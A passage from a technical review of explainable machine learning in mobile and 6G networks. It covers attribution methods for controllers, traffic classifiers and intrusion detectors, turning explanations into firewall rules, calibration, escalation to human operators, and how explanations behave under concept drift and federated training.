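Engineers could avoid the naming problem and still use SHAP by treating the autoencoder and the controller as one function and attributing the decision to the original 90 measurements. With ten times as many inputs, though, the calculation would probably take even longer.

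EXPLORA avoids the compressed numbers by recording what happens after each action:

1. It makes each distinct action a node in a graph.
2. At that node, it stores how the bitrate, the packet count and the queue length of each slice behaved after the action.
3. It draws a link from each action to the one that followed.
4. For each link, it compares the stored measurements and notes whether the controller changed the capacity, the sharing rule, both or neither.
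5. It trains a small decision tree on these comparisons to summarise them.

This took 2.3 seconds on average. The summary showed that a controller designed to favour high bitrates tended to keep the capacity fixed and change the sharing rule when the bitrate held steady. When the controller kept the rule and changed the capacity, the bitrate tended to fall.

The graph shows what usually follows an action, while SHAP shows which inputs led to it, so the two run times are for different kinds of explanation. The graph also can't separate the effect of an action from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as a user moving out of range.

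EXPLORA also used the graph to correct the controller. When an action's expected reward was below the recent average, EXPLORA checked which actions had previously followed the preceding action and substituted a better one if it found one. On Colosseum, a large radio network emulator, this raised the median bitrate by 4% and the tail of the distribution by 10%. The gain is evidence that the graph is useful for predicting the network's behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the summary describes how the controller decides. A plain log of past results might have produced the same gain.

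Later work tries to explain decisions more directly. Terra's thesis combines feature attribution with reward decomposition, which splits the expected reward into its parts. For an antenna controller, this could show that one tilt was chosen for its better coverage despite more interference, and which measurements led to that estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) adds that an explanation method must be fast enough for the control loop. EXPLORA takes 2.3 seconds, which is too long for an xApp that must act within one second, although looking up an action in a finished graph should be much faster.

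Attributions can also show where two controllers may conflict. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) trained a model to predict performance from the radio settings that xApps control, and SHAP ranked transmission power as the main influence on throughput. If one xApp raises the power to speed up downloads while another changes a second influential setting to save energy, they may counteract each other.

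### Telling kinds of traffic apart

Encryption hides the contents of most traffic, so an operator that wants to treat video differently from messaging has to recognise it from its outward pattern. SHAP can score each indicator separately for each traffic class. An engineer could use these scores to find out why the classifier makes particular errors, such as confusing video chat with streaming. Tassie and colleagues used them only to select indicators. Picking the top two for each class gave lower accuracy (80.8%) than picking the top eight overall (83.6%).

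The streaming data came from Netflix and the video chats from Facebook Messenger. High attribution scores for download speed and queue length therefore can't show whether the model learned to recognise streaming in general or only Netflix. Testing it on another streaming service would show which it had learned.

Attributions can also describe unlabelled groups of traffic. Barnard reviews EXPLAIN-IT, a method tested on encrypted video. It clusters the traffic, trains a classifier to reproduce the clusters, and explains the classifier with LIME. It found features associated with video resolution and poor network performance, which gave the clusters a meaning. However, LIME explains the classifier rather than the clusters, so the description is reliable only if the classifier reproduces the clusters well. The description may also go out of date when applications change or the operator adds new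 classes.

### What management teams need that security teams don't

A security analyst wants to know whether an alert is real and what happened, whereas a network engineer usually knows that the service is slow and wants to know which setting to change. The dataset therefore has to include the settings, and the explanation has to separate them from conditions the engineer can't control, such as the weather or the size of a concert crowd. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* recommends what-if analysis for this purpose and warns that an overall feature ranking often can't explain why one cell or stretch of road does badly at a particular time.

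Engineers also need to see patterns across many cells. One slow hour may come from a single phone at the edge of a cell, which wouldn't justify moving an antenna. In Cilínio and colleagues' data, 8 of the 19 sites had mainly radio faults over the month and 11 had mainly capacity faults. These monthly patterns are a better basis than a single hour for deciding where to send a crew. The two kinds of site would also need different budgets, since adding a cell costs far more than tilting an antenna.

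The errors also have different costs. An operator that reserves too little capacity for a slice may pay a penalty, while one that reserves too much wastes capacity it could have sold. An explanation of a forecast should therefore show both what produced the most likely value and what could make demand exceed it. Speed often matters less than in security, because an engineer who reviews antenna settings once a month can wait a day for an explanation.

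## Can a network act on an explanation without a person?

A network can act on an alert without a person or an explanation. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey by Hussain, Bilal and colleagues (2026), describes an xApp by Moore and colleagues that detects attacks on a radio testbed and isolates the source in under a second. Its detector wrongly flags 2.2% of benign traffic. Software that receives only "attack" or "benign" can only block or allow, so each false alarm would cut off legitimate traffic.

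To respond more narrowly, the software needs output that identifies what to act on. If the alert about the session-deletion flood listed the features that drove it, the software could limit deletion requests from one server and leave its other messages alone. Other kinds of output also allow milder responses. Hussain and colleagues suggest that a network with a numeric score could first require a new login or cut the bandwidth, and end the session only above a second threshold. With a named attack type, the network could choose a prepared response. Driving features add the fields that a blocking rule should match.

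### From an alert to a firewall rule

Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *xNIDS*, built a system that turns explanations into blocking rules. It works with detectors that judge each packet in light of earlier ones, and produces an explanation in four steps:

1. It searches for a short stretch of past inputs that reproduces the detector's output to within 0.01. It then removes hosts and protocols that make no difference.
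2. It makes altered copies of these inputs and samples recent ones more heavily, because they usually matter more.
3. It groups features that belong together. A TCP port, for example, means something only if the packet uses TCP.
4. It fits a linear model to the detector's outputs on the copies. The coefficients are the explanation.

The fit minimises

(1/2n) ‖y − g‖² + (1 − α)λ Σ √p(q) ‖β(q)‖₂ + αλ ‖β‖₁

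where y holds the detector's outputs for n copies, g the linear model's predictions, β all the coefficients, and β(q) those of group q, which has p(q) features. The first penalty removes whole groups and the second removes single features, so few remain. The method is close to LIME, with history and grouping added. The history matters, because for 26% to 36% of attack inputs, depending on the dataset, the latest input alone held too little information for a useful explanation.

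The paper follows one alert through to a rule. The explanation lists TCP, the flag that requests a connection, and one sender's address.

| Step | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Count what the relevant packets share | 12 have the same address, 9 the same protocol, 9 the same port |
| Choose a scope | The address has the highest count and only one protocol matters, so the rule should cover one flow |
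| Apply the operator's strategy | "Aggressive", which widens the rule to the whole host |
| Write a general rule | Drop everything from this address for 600 seconds |
| Translate it | One version for OpenFlow switches, one for the iptables firewall |

The aggressive strategy discards most of the information in the explanation. The other two strategies, "passive" and "assertive", would have dropped only connection requests from that address. xNIDS also can't set the time limit in iptables, so that version of the block would last until someone removed it.

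The method takes the rule's fields from the attribution but sets the rule's scope from simple packet counts. It also needs fields that a firewall can match, such as an address or a port. If a detector relied on the record numbers in 5G-NIDD, the method could not build a rule from its attributions.

Wei and colleagues tested the rules on recorded traffic from two datasets, neither from a mobile network. The table shows average block rates while the rules were active.

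| Strategy | Malicious traffic blocked | Benign traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Passive (flows only) | 74.3% | 0.32% |
| Assertive (scope unchanged) | 95.7% | 1.46% |
| Aggressive (whole hosts) | 97.3% | Much higher; no average given |

The passive rules missed more because an infected host could continue its attack over another protocol. After the researchers used the explanations to correct errors, the passive and assertive strategies blocked less than 0.04% of benign traffic.

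The corrections reduced the number of harmless inputs the rules dropped from 216,358 to 16,510. The largest group dropped before the corrections was 137,583 harmless inputs from infected hosts. The detector still flagged all of these afterwards, but the corrected rule dropped none of them because it applied only to malicious connection requests. Most of the remaining improvement came from retraining the detectors.

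Repeatability is a weaker point. When the researchers explained the same input several times, 81% to 91% of the top features appeared in every run, compared with at most 64% for the explanation methods LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. An analyst could tolerate that variation, but software that writes rules from the top features might block different traffic if it processed the same alert twice.

### Is there time for an explanation?

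An xApp has 10 milliseconds to one second for its whole control loop, and an rApp can take longer. More than 90% of xNIDS explanations took under 600 milliseconds, and writing a rule added about 25 milliseconds. Those explanations would fit in a one-second xApp loop if everything else took less than about 375 milliseconds. VoTE-XAI and SHAP took roughly 1 to 34 milliseconds in the 5G comparison, which leaves more time for the rest of the loop. Protocol-aware LIME took 1.7 seconds, so it would suit only an rApp.

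The time available also depends on the response. Hussain and colleagues give these approximate figures:

| Response | Time to take effect | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Block radio capacity in a base station's scheduler | 1 ms | One cell |
| Throttle through an xApp | 10–100 ms | A group of cells |
| Move capacity between slices | 100 ms | One slice |
| Change policy through an rApp | 1 s | The whole network |

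The survey cites a 5G testbed experiment in which an xApp by Nguyen and colleagues detected a storm of connection requests in 90 milliseconds, leaving 60 milliseconds before the base station was overloaded. An xNIDS explanation would take about ten times the remaining time, and a SHAP explanation would take half of it.

Hussain and colleagues propose that a loop is fast enough if its 99th-percentile times for sensing, detecting and acting, plus the time to hand over the alert, add up to less than the service's limit. For collision warnings between vehicles, which have a limit of 3 milliseconds, they calculate 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.3 milliseconds. This total is calculated rather than measured, and it allows 1.2 milliseconds for a command that takes 10 to 100 milliseconds according to their own overview. It also has no separate entry for computing an explanation.

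The test can pass a loop that is too slow, because it wrongly treats the sum of the three stages' 99th-percentile times as an upper bound on the loop's own 99th percentile. If each stage is very slow in 0.9% of cases, at different times, every stage passes at the 99th percentile, but the loop is late 2.7% of the time. An operator has to time the whole loop, including the explanation.

An xApp could work around the limit by throttling a device on the score alone, then narrowing or lifting the restriction when the explanation arrives. The survey similarly recommends using fast radio controls first, then slower measures to sustain the response.

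### XAInomaly: an explainer inside the RIC

*XAInomaly* (Basaran and Dressler, 2025) describes a chain of xApps in which one detects anomalies, a second explains them, and a third decides whether to move the affected device to a neighbouring cell, rather than whether to block it. The data were 10,000 records published by the O-RAN software community, with features such as signal strength, signal quality and throughput. About a quarter were labelled as anomalies, which reflect poor radio conditions rather than attacks. Simulated base stations sent measurements to the xApps.

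The detector is a contractive autoencoder. Like other autoencoders, it flags records that it reconstructs badly, but its training also penalises a compressed representation that reacts strongly to small changes in the input. The training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖∂z/∂x‖² + a classification error for the few labelled records

where x is the input, x̂ its reconstruction and z the compressed representation. The penalty is meant to make the model ignore noise.

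The model has 8,180 trainable parameters, compared with 30,491 for the autoencoder in Basaran and Dressler's first version of *XAInomaly* (2024). With only 100 labelled records, the model's average recall over the two classes was 80%, against 72% for the older model. With all the labels, it was 91%, against 89%. Its accuracy is less clear, because one comparison shows more than 95% but the training curves level off at about 82% on validation data, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two.

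Kernel SHAP solves a new regression for every alert. FastSHAP, an existing method, instead trains a second neural network once to predict the Shapley values, so each explanation needs only a single pass through that network. Training draws random records and random sets of known features, and minimises

(f(s) − f(0) − sᵀφ)²

where f(s) is the detector's output when only the features in set s are known, f(0) its output when none are, and sᵀφ the sum of the predicted attributions for the known features. Basaran and Dressler's variant, fastSHAP-C, adds two measures of the explainer's error, which other xApps can request.

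| Explainer | Autoencoder | Run time | Reported CPU use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | First | 320.4 s | 0.88% |
| FastSHAP | First | 48.0 s | 0.67% |
| fastSHAP-C | First | 33.6 s | 0.52% |
| fastSHAP-C | New | 22.1 s | 0.47% |

The paper reports a 34% improvement in run time over competitors, but this is the difference between the last two rows, so it comes from changing the detector. On the same detector, fastSHAP-C was 30% faster than FastSHAP. This is puzzling because fastSHAP-C's pseudocode only adds the two error measures to FastSHAP's.

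All these run times are in seconds, and the researchers don't say how many records each run explained. In a second test, they profiled the system over one hour and six hours on a large server. fastSHAP-C took 3.5 and 8.2 seconds, compared with 8.2 and 29.2 seconds for standard SHAP on the same detector. A single alert might take only milliseconds, since the explainer network needs one pass, but the paper gives no time for one alert or for the complete chain. The researchers also didn't test whether the handovers improved anyone's service.

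The fast explainer's top feature matched that of the slower methods in more than 80% of cases. In the other cases, a response based on the top feature could have differed depending on the method.

The traffic-steering xApp requests one of the error measures, called a confidence score, to judge how far to trust the anomaly. The score is the average gap between the detector's output and the sum of the attributions, so a low value is good. One passage says instead that a high value indicates accurate explanations, and an xApp that followed it would trust the worst explanations most. The formula in the text also omits the detector's expected score. For the toy flood detector, exact Shapley values add up to 0.80 while the output is 0.90, so a perfect explanation would get an error of 0.10. The pseudocode subtracts the expected score and avoids this problem. Even a correct version measures only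 how well the explainer reproduces the detector's output, so a perfect explainer gets a perfect score even when the detector is wrong.

### What calibration adds

A detector's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right:

P(attack | confidence = p) = p

To check calibration, engineers group labelled flows into bands by the model's confidence that they are attacks, then compare each band's average confidence with its actual share of attacks. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap, weighted by the number of flows in each band. Nearly all network flows are benign and get a confidence near zero, so the error can be very low even when the alerts are badly calibrated, and an operator should calculate it for the alerts alone.

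Attributions can't replace this check, because they only divide the detector's score among its input features. Suppose an engineer doubled a detector's output on the log-odds scale. A confidence of 90% would become 98.8%, and every SHAP value would double. The detector would be no more accurate, since every verdict at a 50% threshold would stay the same, and the feature ranking wouldn't reveal the change because it would stay the same too.

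Calibration on a test set also has to be adjusted for live traffic. If attacks and benign flows otherwise look the same in both,

live odds = test odds × (odds of an attack in live traffic ÷ odds of an attack in the test set)

This is how the 99.96% confidence in the example of a billion flows a day becomes 0.26%.

With a live probability, an operator can work out when to act. If a wrong response costs W and letting a real attack continue costs M, acting is worthwhile when

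p > W / (W + M)

If disconnecting a legitimate server does 20 times as much harm as leaving an attack alone until a person looks, the network should disconnect a server only when the probability of an attack is above 95%. If limiting one type of message does half as much harm as leaving the attack alone, the network should limit it when the probability is above 33%. An explanation can make this narrower, less harmful response possible, and calibration provides the probability to compare with the threshold. Both thresholds assume that the response stops the attack, but xNIDS's narrowest rules let a quarter of the malicious traffic through.

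### Explanations as messages between machines

*Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* proposes that detectors send attributions to xApps, rApps and policy engines as compact records in a standard format, each with a calibrated confidence. The receiving software could aim its response at the features that drove the detection, and could treat features that the user supplies, such as a port number, differently from features that the operator controls. This is a position paper from September 2026 and contains no experiments.

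One proposal is to estimate confidence from the detector's internal representation, for example from how close a flow lies to known normal traffic. A flow near the boundary would count as uncertain, and one far from normal as a confident anomaly. But distance from normal traffic is not the probability of an attack, because traffic during the first large maintenance shutdown will also lie far from normal. Engineers would still need labelled live alerts to turn distances into probabilities.

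Hussain and colleagues propose a similar message with four fields: a calibrated probability, the type of attack, the attributions as evidence, and an expiry time so that software doesn't act on an old alert. Nobody has tested this format in a working loop either. The message should also identify the background data, because the attributions depend on it.

The position paper's most ambitious proposal is for operators to exchange such records, so that each could check another's alert against its own model before acting. Agreement between the models would be weaker evidence than it appears, because the paper also proposes that operators train their models together, with a term in the training objective that makes neighbouring models more similar. Models trained this way may share the same mistake.

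### What a wrong block costs, and when to ask a person

If an intruder floods the user plane function from a hijacked session management function, blocking the hijacked function's whole host would help the attacker by cutting off its subscribers. If the traffic came from planned maintenance, the block itself would cause an outage.

Hussain and colleagues assess the harm from automatic action by the share of legitimate traffic blocked, the time to restore service, and the importance of what was lost, since blocking a heart monitor is worse than blocking an electricity meter. They argue that every automatic action must be reversible about as quickly as it was taken. A throttled device also keeps sending some traffic, which lets the operator check whether the verdict was right, whereas a full block removes much of that evidence.

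The position paper proposes escalating to a person when the attributions match no known threat, or when a flow looks unfamiliar and the confidence is too low to justify an automatic response. Actions that are broad or hard to reverse should also need approval, however confident the detector is. These include xNIDS's example rule against a network scan, which blocks a device for as long as possible.

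*Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, presents Iceman, a tool that signals when a detector's verdict deserves a second look. Iceman computes in advance the regions where small changes to an input would flip the verdict, since flows in or near those regions may have been altered to evade detection. It returns four types of alert instead of two, each with a recommended action. In tests, it assigned the right type in more than 98% of cases under attack. Iceman helps people decide which alerts to open first, but Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani did not connect it to an automatic response.

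Nobody can review an alert within an xApp's time limit. To escalate an alert, the network therefore has to apply a narrow measure that expires automatically, and a person then decides whether to extend, widen or cancel it.

### Protecting the explainer

Explanations can themselves be manipulated, so an operator that lets them trigger actions has to protect the explainer as carefully as the detector.

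The first safeguard is to query the detector only with valid records. The detector's responses to impossible traffic can't influence an explainer that follows the protocol rules of El-Mahmoud and colleagues. xNIDS's feature groups preserve some of the dependencies in these rules, but they don't guarantee that every altered copy of a record could occur on a network.

Access control is the second safeguard. Hussain and colleagues recommend limiting how many explanations each user or application can request, giving some of them only aggregated results, and logging every request. An xApp that needs only one port number to write a rule does not need the full list of scores.

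The third is to monitor integrity. In their position paper, Hussain and colleagues suggest storing each explanation with the model version, the input and a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's parameters, then signing the records so that later changes are detectable. A record would take a few hundred bytes, but a signature designed to withstand quantum computers takes about 3,300, so they would sign records in batches. Signatures can't show that an explanation was sound when the software created it. To check that, Hussain and colleagues propose comparing the distribution of recent attributions with a trusted baseline, the same signal they would use to detect concept drift. They present this as a hypothesis, and testing it would require a reliable baseline and realistic examples of tampering.

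## What happens to explanations when the detector keeps learning?

A signed explanation shows why one version of a detector raised an alert. By the time an auditor reads it, the operator may have retrained the detector, and the new version might give the same flow a different verdict, or the same verdict for different reasons. The surrounding traffic may also have changed.

### Four things that can change

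| What changes | Example in a mobile network | Effect on a past explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The traffic | A firmware update makes a million smart meters re-register at the same hour every night | It still describes the verdict, but its background data no longer represents normal traffic |
| The correct labels | Nightly bursts of session deletions come from a maintenance script, until an intruder takes over the server that runs it | It still describes the verdict, but the same verdict would now be wrong |
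| The features | New base stations report an extra signal measurement and omit an old one | It may name a measurement that the detector no longer receives |
| The model | Engineers retrain the detector every month | It describes a detector that is no longer in service |

Researchers use "drift" loosely for several kinds of change. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) separates data drift, in which behaviours stay the same and only their frequency changes, from concept drift, which redefines the behaviours themselves. Concept drift is harder to notice because it can make a detector wrong while the observed data look unchanged.

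### Why an explanation needs its model and background data

The toy flood detector from earlier scores a quiet flow 0.10. It scores a flow 0.50 if the flow has only many unanswered requests (A), 0.30 if it has only a high packet rate (B), and 0.90 if it is a flood with both. With quiet flows as the baseline, the flood's attributions are 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B.

Suppose retraining changes the two middle scores to 0.70 and 0.10. The flood still scores 0.90, but its attributions are now 0.70 and 0.10. If engineers had kept the old detector and switched to busy-hour background data, the attributions would have been 0.60 and 0. With an earlier detector that received only the packet rate and gave quiet flows and floods the same scores as the later detectors, all 0.80 would have been attributed to the packet rate. An auditor who recomputes the explanation months later could get any of these results,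 and only one matches what the analyst saw.

An operator therefore has to store more than the scores. A usable record contains:

- the flow's feature values, as the detector received them
- the model version and the alert threshold
- the definition of each feature, and the version of the software that measured it
- the background data, or the baseline for integrated gradients
- the explanation method, its settings and any random seed

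The background data can be small. A hundred flows with 83 features, at eight bytes per value, take up about 66 kilobytes, and thousands of explanations can share one copy. TreeSHAP's default method needs only the stored model, because it uses training-data proportions saved in the trees. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, describes monitoring rules that engineers keep under version control, and explanation settings could be kept there too.

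Background flows are usually records of real subscribers' traffic, so they are sensitive. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) warns that drift methods create storage and security problems if they keep training data wherever they run. An operator could use artificial flows instead, but these would represent live traffic less well.

### CADE: which flows are unlike the training data?

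Retraining needs labels, and analysts can label only a small share of the traffic. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, built a system that picks out flows unlike anything in the training data and lists the features that make each one unusual:

1. It trains an autoencoder on labelled data so that the compressed versions of two flows lie close together if they belong to the same class and far apart if they don't.
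2. It finds the centre of each class and the typical spread of distances from it.
3. It flags a new flow if the flow is too far from every centre, given each class's own spread.
4. To explain the flag, it looks for a small set of features whose values, if replaced by those of a typical flow from the nearest class, would bring the new flow closest to that class's centre.

For each pair of training flows, the training minimises

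reconstruction error + λ [ (1 − y) d² + y max(0, m − d)² ]

where d is the distance between the two compressed flows, y is 1 if they belong to different classes and 0 otherwise, and m is the distance beyond which different classes no longer need pushing apart.

Yang's team tested CADE on 130,702 flows from a public dataset of computer-network attacks, leaving each of three attack types out of the training data in turn and checking whether CADE flagged it. CADE's average F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.74 for an ordinary autoencoder.

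The explanations did less well on network flows than on Android malware. For one type of network attack, replacing the selected features (16 of 83 on average) cut the distance to the nearest class by 80%, but only 1.41% of the altered flows came close enough to count as members of that class, compared with 97.64% for Android malware. An analyst could still use these features as leads, but for nearly all of these flows they don't fully explain why the detector flagged them.

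CADE also explains something different from SHAP. It shows why a flow is unlike past traffic, but the detector may not use that difference. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* criticises CADE because its autoencoder is separate from the detector and may overlook the patterns the detector uses.

### OWAD: when normal traffic changes

A detector trained only on normal traffic raises false alarms when normal behaviour changes. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with OWAD, which rescales the detector's scores and tests statistically whether the scores of old and new samples follow the same distribution. It then searches for a small number of new samples that, together with some of the old ones, reproduce the new distribution. These new samples serve as the explanation of the change, and analysts label them and remove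 any attacks. OWAD then updates the detector, penalising changes to the parameters that matter most to the old samples that still apply.

Han's team tried OWAD on security logs from a power-grid operator in China. The table shows the number of false alarms on three devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after an update in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update, as OWAD found no shift |
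| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The selected samples helped the researchers find the causes. On device B, the number of users and the use of a file-transfer service had changed. On device C, a system update had changed the order in which services ran. A software upgrade in a 5G core could plausibly have the same effect. An operator took half an hour to check about 200 log entries for one device. The logs contained no confirmed attacks, so nobody knows whether the updated detectors missed more attacks.

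Later systems differ in when they update the detector. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares its own method with OWAD and with SSF, which updates the model whether or not anything has shifted. Constant updating avoids the risk of missing a shift but leaves the operator more model versions to store.

DriftXpert, presented in *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), aims to send only drifted flows to analysts. In an enterprise network, about 3% of sampled flows (1,357 of 42,875) drifted from one month to the next, so labelling only those would save a lot of work. However, in tests where few flows drift, the paper reports a macro-recall of 84% and a macro-precision of 50.07%. If these are plain averages over drifted and unchanged flows, precision must be close to 100% for unchanged flows and about 0.14% for drifted ones. Analysts would then have to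 examine roughly 700 flagged flows to find one that had drifted.

### When the measurements change

Equipment from different vendors reports different measurements, and an upgrade can add new ones. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues studied this in *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025), using an adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees that keeps updating as data arrive. They trained it in steps on measurements from an Irish radio testbed, starting with three features and adding one at step 10 and two more at step 20, when accuracy rose from about 64% to 72%. The paper describes the task in one place as separating benign traffic from attacks and in another as recognising how users move, so the result is weak evidence about intrusion detection.

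The researchers also wanted to explain the model after every update, which is slow with SHAP. A faster method, mean decrease in impurity (MDI), scores a feature by how well the tests on it separate the classes in the training data. Their method, DAFI, runs SHAP when the latest batch of data differs enough from the previous one, and MDI otherwise.

| Method | Run time | Same top features as SHAP, in the same order |
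|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1,488 s | 100% |
| DAFI | 674 s | 40% |
| MDI | 9 s | 9% |

DAFI matches SHAP perfectly whenever it runs SHAP, so much of its advantage over MDI comes from its design. A fairer comparison would run SHAP on the same number of randomly chosen batches, which Belkhiter's team didn't try.

DAFI also makes explanations harder to compare over time. MDI and SHAP rarely produce the same feature ranking, so the top feature could change from one day to the next only because DAFI had switched methods. An operator would have to record which method produced each explanation.

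### Classifiers trained in steps

New apps appear constantly, and retraining a traffic classifier from scratch for each one takes a lot of computation. In class-incremental learning, engineers train an existing model on new classes in steps, usually with only a few stored examples of the old ones. The model tends to forget old classes or favour new ones.

Bovenzi, Nascita and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Class Incremental Learning in Deep Learning Traffic Classification*, tested many class incremental techniques on traffic from 40 Android apps, varying the number of steps and the number of apps added in each. They found the techniques promising but still immature. Nascita, Cerasuolo and colleagues examined how to explain such classifiers in a 2023 paper on mobile traffic. Carillo, Cerasuolo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable federated class incremental learning for Encrypted Network Traffic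 classification*, extended the idea to several sites that train together. The best techniques reached an F1 of 82% with two sites and 79% with ten. The researchers used attributions to examine a layer that corrects each site's bias between classes, which helps developers check the model but doesn't help an analyst.

Adding a class can change an explanation even if the model treats the flow's features as before. Suppose a flow's score for "video streaming" fell from 0.80 to 0.45 when the operator added a class for a new streaming app, because the new class took some of the probability. The flow's SHAP values would probably shrink along with the score. The record therefore also needs to list the classes the model knew at the time.

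### Can attributions reveal drift before accuracy falls?

Labels for live traffic arrive late or never, so an early warning that needs no labels would be valuable. Some researchers propose monitoring the attributions, as Hussain and colleagues did for 6G. *Explanation Shift* (2023) argues that shifts in attributions are more informative about a model's behaviour than shifts in its inputs or predictions.

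With a frozen detector and fixed background data, an exact attribution depends only on the input. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of attributions does too, even if the correct labels change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which favours attribution monitoring, acknowledges that its approach can't detect concept drift.

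The toy detector shows what a monitor can and can't detect. Suppose the detector raises an alert for scores above 0.60, and that in the first month 80% of flows are quiet, 10% have only A high (the operator's own port scans) and 10% have only B high (busy-hour traffic). All are harmless and none triggers an alert. The table compares three possible second months, using average attributions calculated against the quiet background.

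| Month | Average for A | Average for B | Test on the joint inputs | Accuracy, once labels arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.04 | 0.02 | | 100% |
| Intruders now run the scans | 0.04 | 0.02 | No change | 90% |
| High A and high B now occur together, in floods | 0.05 | 0.03 | Change | 100% |
| Same traffic as the first month, retrained detector | 0.06 | 0 | No change | 90% |

When intruders take over the scans, the detector misses all of them and the attributions do not change. A test on the inputs also fails to detect the problem, which only labels reveal.

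In the floods, A is still high in 10% of flows and so is B, so a test on either feature alone finds nothing. The average attributions rise because the detector gives extra weight to the combination. If it simply added 0.40 for A and 0.20 for B, the averages would stay at 0.04 and 0.02. A test on the joint inputs, such as a classifier trained to tell the two months' flows apart, would find the change in either case. Counting alerts would also reveal it, since they rise from none to 10% of flows. The detector is still right about every flow, so here the rise in attributions would wrongly suggest a drop in accuracy.

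The retrained detector's attributions do change along with its accuracy, because the new model flags the harmless scans. But the operator already knows it retrained the model.

The explainer computes attributions from the detector's inputs, so they can't contain information about drift that the inputs lack. They may still be more practical to monitor than the inputs, because they filter out real but distracting changes in features the detector doesn't use.

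Delayed labels can miss rare errors if the labelled flows are chosen at random. If 10% of flows are newly misclassified, 50 randomly chosen labelled flows have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. If one flow in 10,000 is misclassified, the chance is only 0.5%. Engineers therefore have to choose which flows to label, for instance those from scheduled jobs that the detector has learned to ignore.

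### What the experiments found

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested whether attributions change before a model fails. They used graphs (sets of linked nodes), not telecom traffic. In the synthetic graphs, either of two patterns could identify the positive class, and they eroded these patterns while keeping the model and the explainer frozen. They counted the model as failing when its prediction sets no longer contained the right answer the intended 90% of the time.

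Under gradual change, the attributions gave a median warning of 8 to 14.5 time steps, depending on the type of change. The warning comes from redundancy. As the first pattern fades, the model shifts to the second, so the attributions move while the predictions are still right. Of 30 models, 18 could rely well enough on the second pattern, and these gave a median warning of 29 steps when the researchers removed the first pattern's nodes. In the other 12, the warning typically came after the failure had begun.

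There was no warning when both patterns disappeared at the same time. When the researchers added random links instead, the guarantee failed in all 30 runs and the main attribution monitor never raised an alarm. A second monitor, which tracks how importance is spread over the graph, raised one in 29 runs.

Simple statistics about the graph often gave earlier warnings than the attributions. In real Bitcoin transaction data with gradual changes added by the researchers, the main attribution monitor gave 27 steps of warning and no false alarms in 15 unchanged runs. Statistics on the inputs gave 30 to 32 steps of warning but raised false alarms in two or three of the 15. A security team may prefer fewer false alarms to a few extra steps of warning. No monitor gave warning of the one abrupt real event in the data, the shutdown of a darknet market.

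Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that TreeSHAP feature rankings can stay the same while a model gets much worse. They added noise to five datasets, none of them from networks. On one, a random forest's ROC AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) fell from 95% to 85%, but its top five features stayed in the same order. On another, the AUC fell from 90% to 81%, and only one of the top three features remained.

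A ranking is a coarse measure because scores can change a lot without changing the order. Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several monitors and calling for an audit if any of them reacts. Their combination reacted in all 22 cases, including some where accuracy barely changed. They did not test it on unchanged data, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

*LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android malware, compares the top 100 features by SHAP importance from month to month. It uses Kernel SHAP with 100 background samples and 100 test samples per month, so some of the measured change could come from the background samples or Kernel SHAP's random sampling rather than from changes in the malware. An operator that tracks attributions over time should keep the background samples and random seed fixed.

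*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested what happens when only the labels change. In 20 steps, it weakened the link between one input and the outcome without altering the inputs. Standard input monitors raised only sporadic alerts, including some before any change.

### When several operators train one detector

In federated learning, each operator trains on its own traffic and shares only updates to the model's parameters, which a coordinator combines. The operators then all run the same detector, but SHAP needs background data, and nobody has the traffic from every operator.

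If each operator uses its own traffic as the background, the same flow can get different explanations. The toy flood's attributions were 0.50 and 0.30 against quiet flows but 0.25 and 0.35 when half the background was port scans, so operators with those two backgrounds would see different features ranked first.

Operators could compute a joint explanation without pooling their traffic. When a method fills in missing features independently, the attribution against a combined background is the weighted average of the attributions against each operator's background. With equal weights, the toy flood would get 0.375 for A and 0.325 for B. But each operator would need to see the flow, which may contain another operator's customer data.

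There is little evidence on how much explanations differ between sites. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, found no study that mentioned a version of SHAP for background data spread over several sites. It calls the question of whether federated training changes explanations "vastly underexplored". *XAI-SOH-FL* (2026), on intrusion detection for connected devices, points out that feature importance in a shared model may not reflect the traffic at any one site.

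Two studies outside networking reach different results because they compare different things. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), a federated fraud detector had the same ten most important features as a centrally trained one, in almost the same order. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) found that locally produced explanations diverged sharply between sites when their data differed. It trains the model to make the explanations match, which would suit operators that want consistent reports.

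Sharing attributions also creates a privacy risk. In the fraud study, an attacker used SHAP values to guess whether a given record had been in the training data. The guesses were right 62% of the time for the central model and 52% for the federated one, compared with 50% by chance.

Each operator in a federation should record the training round along with its own background data, because the shared model may change after every round, even if that operator contributed nothing to it.

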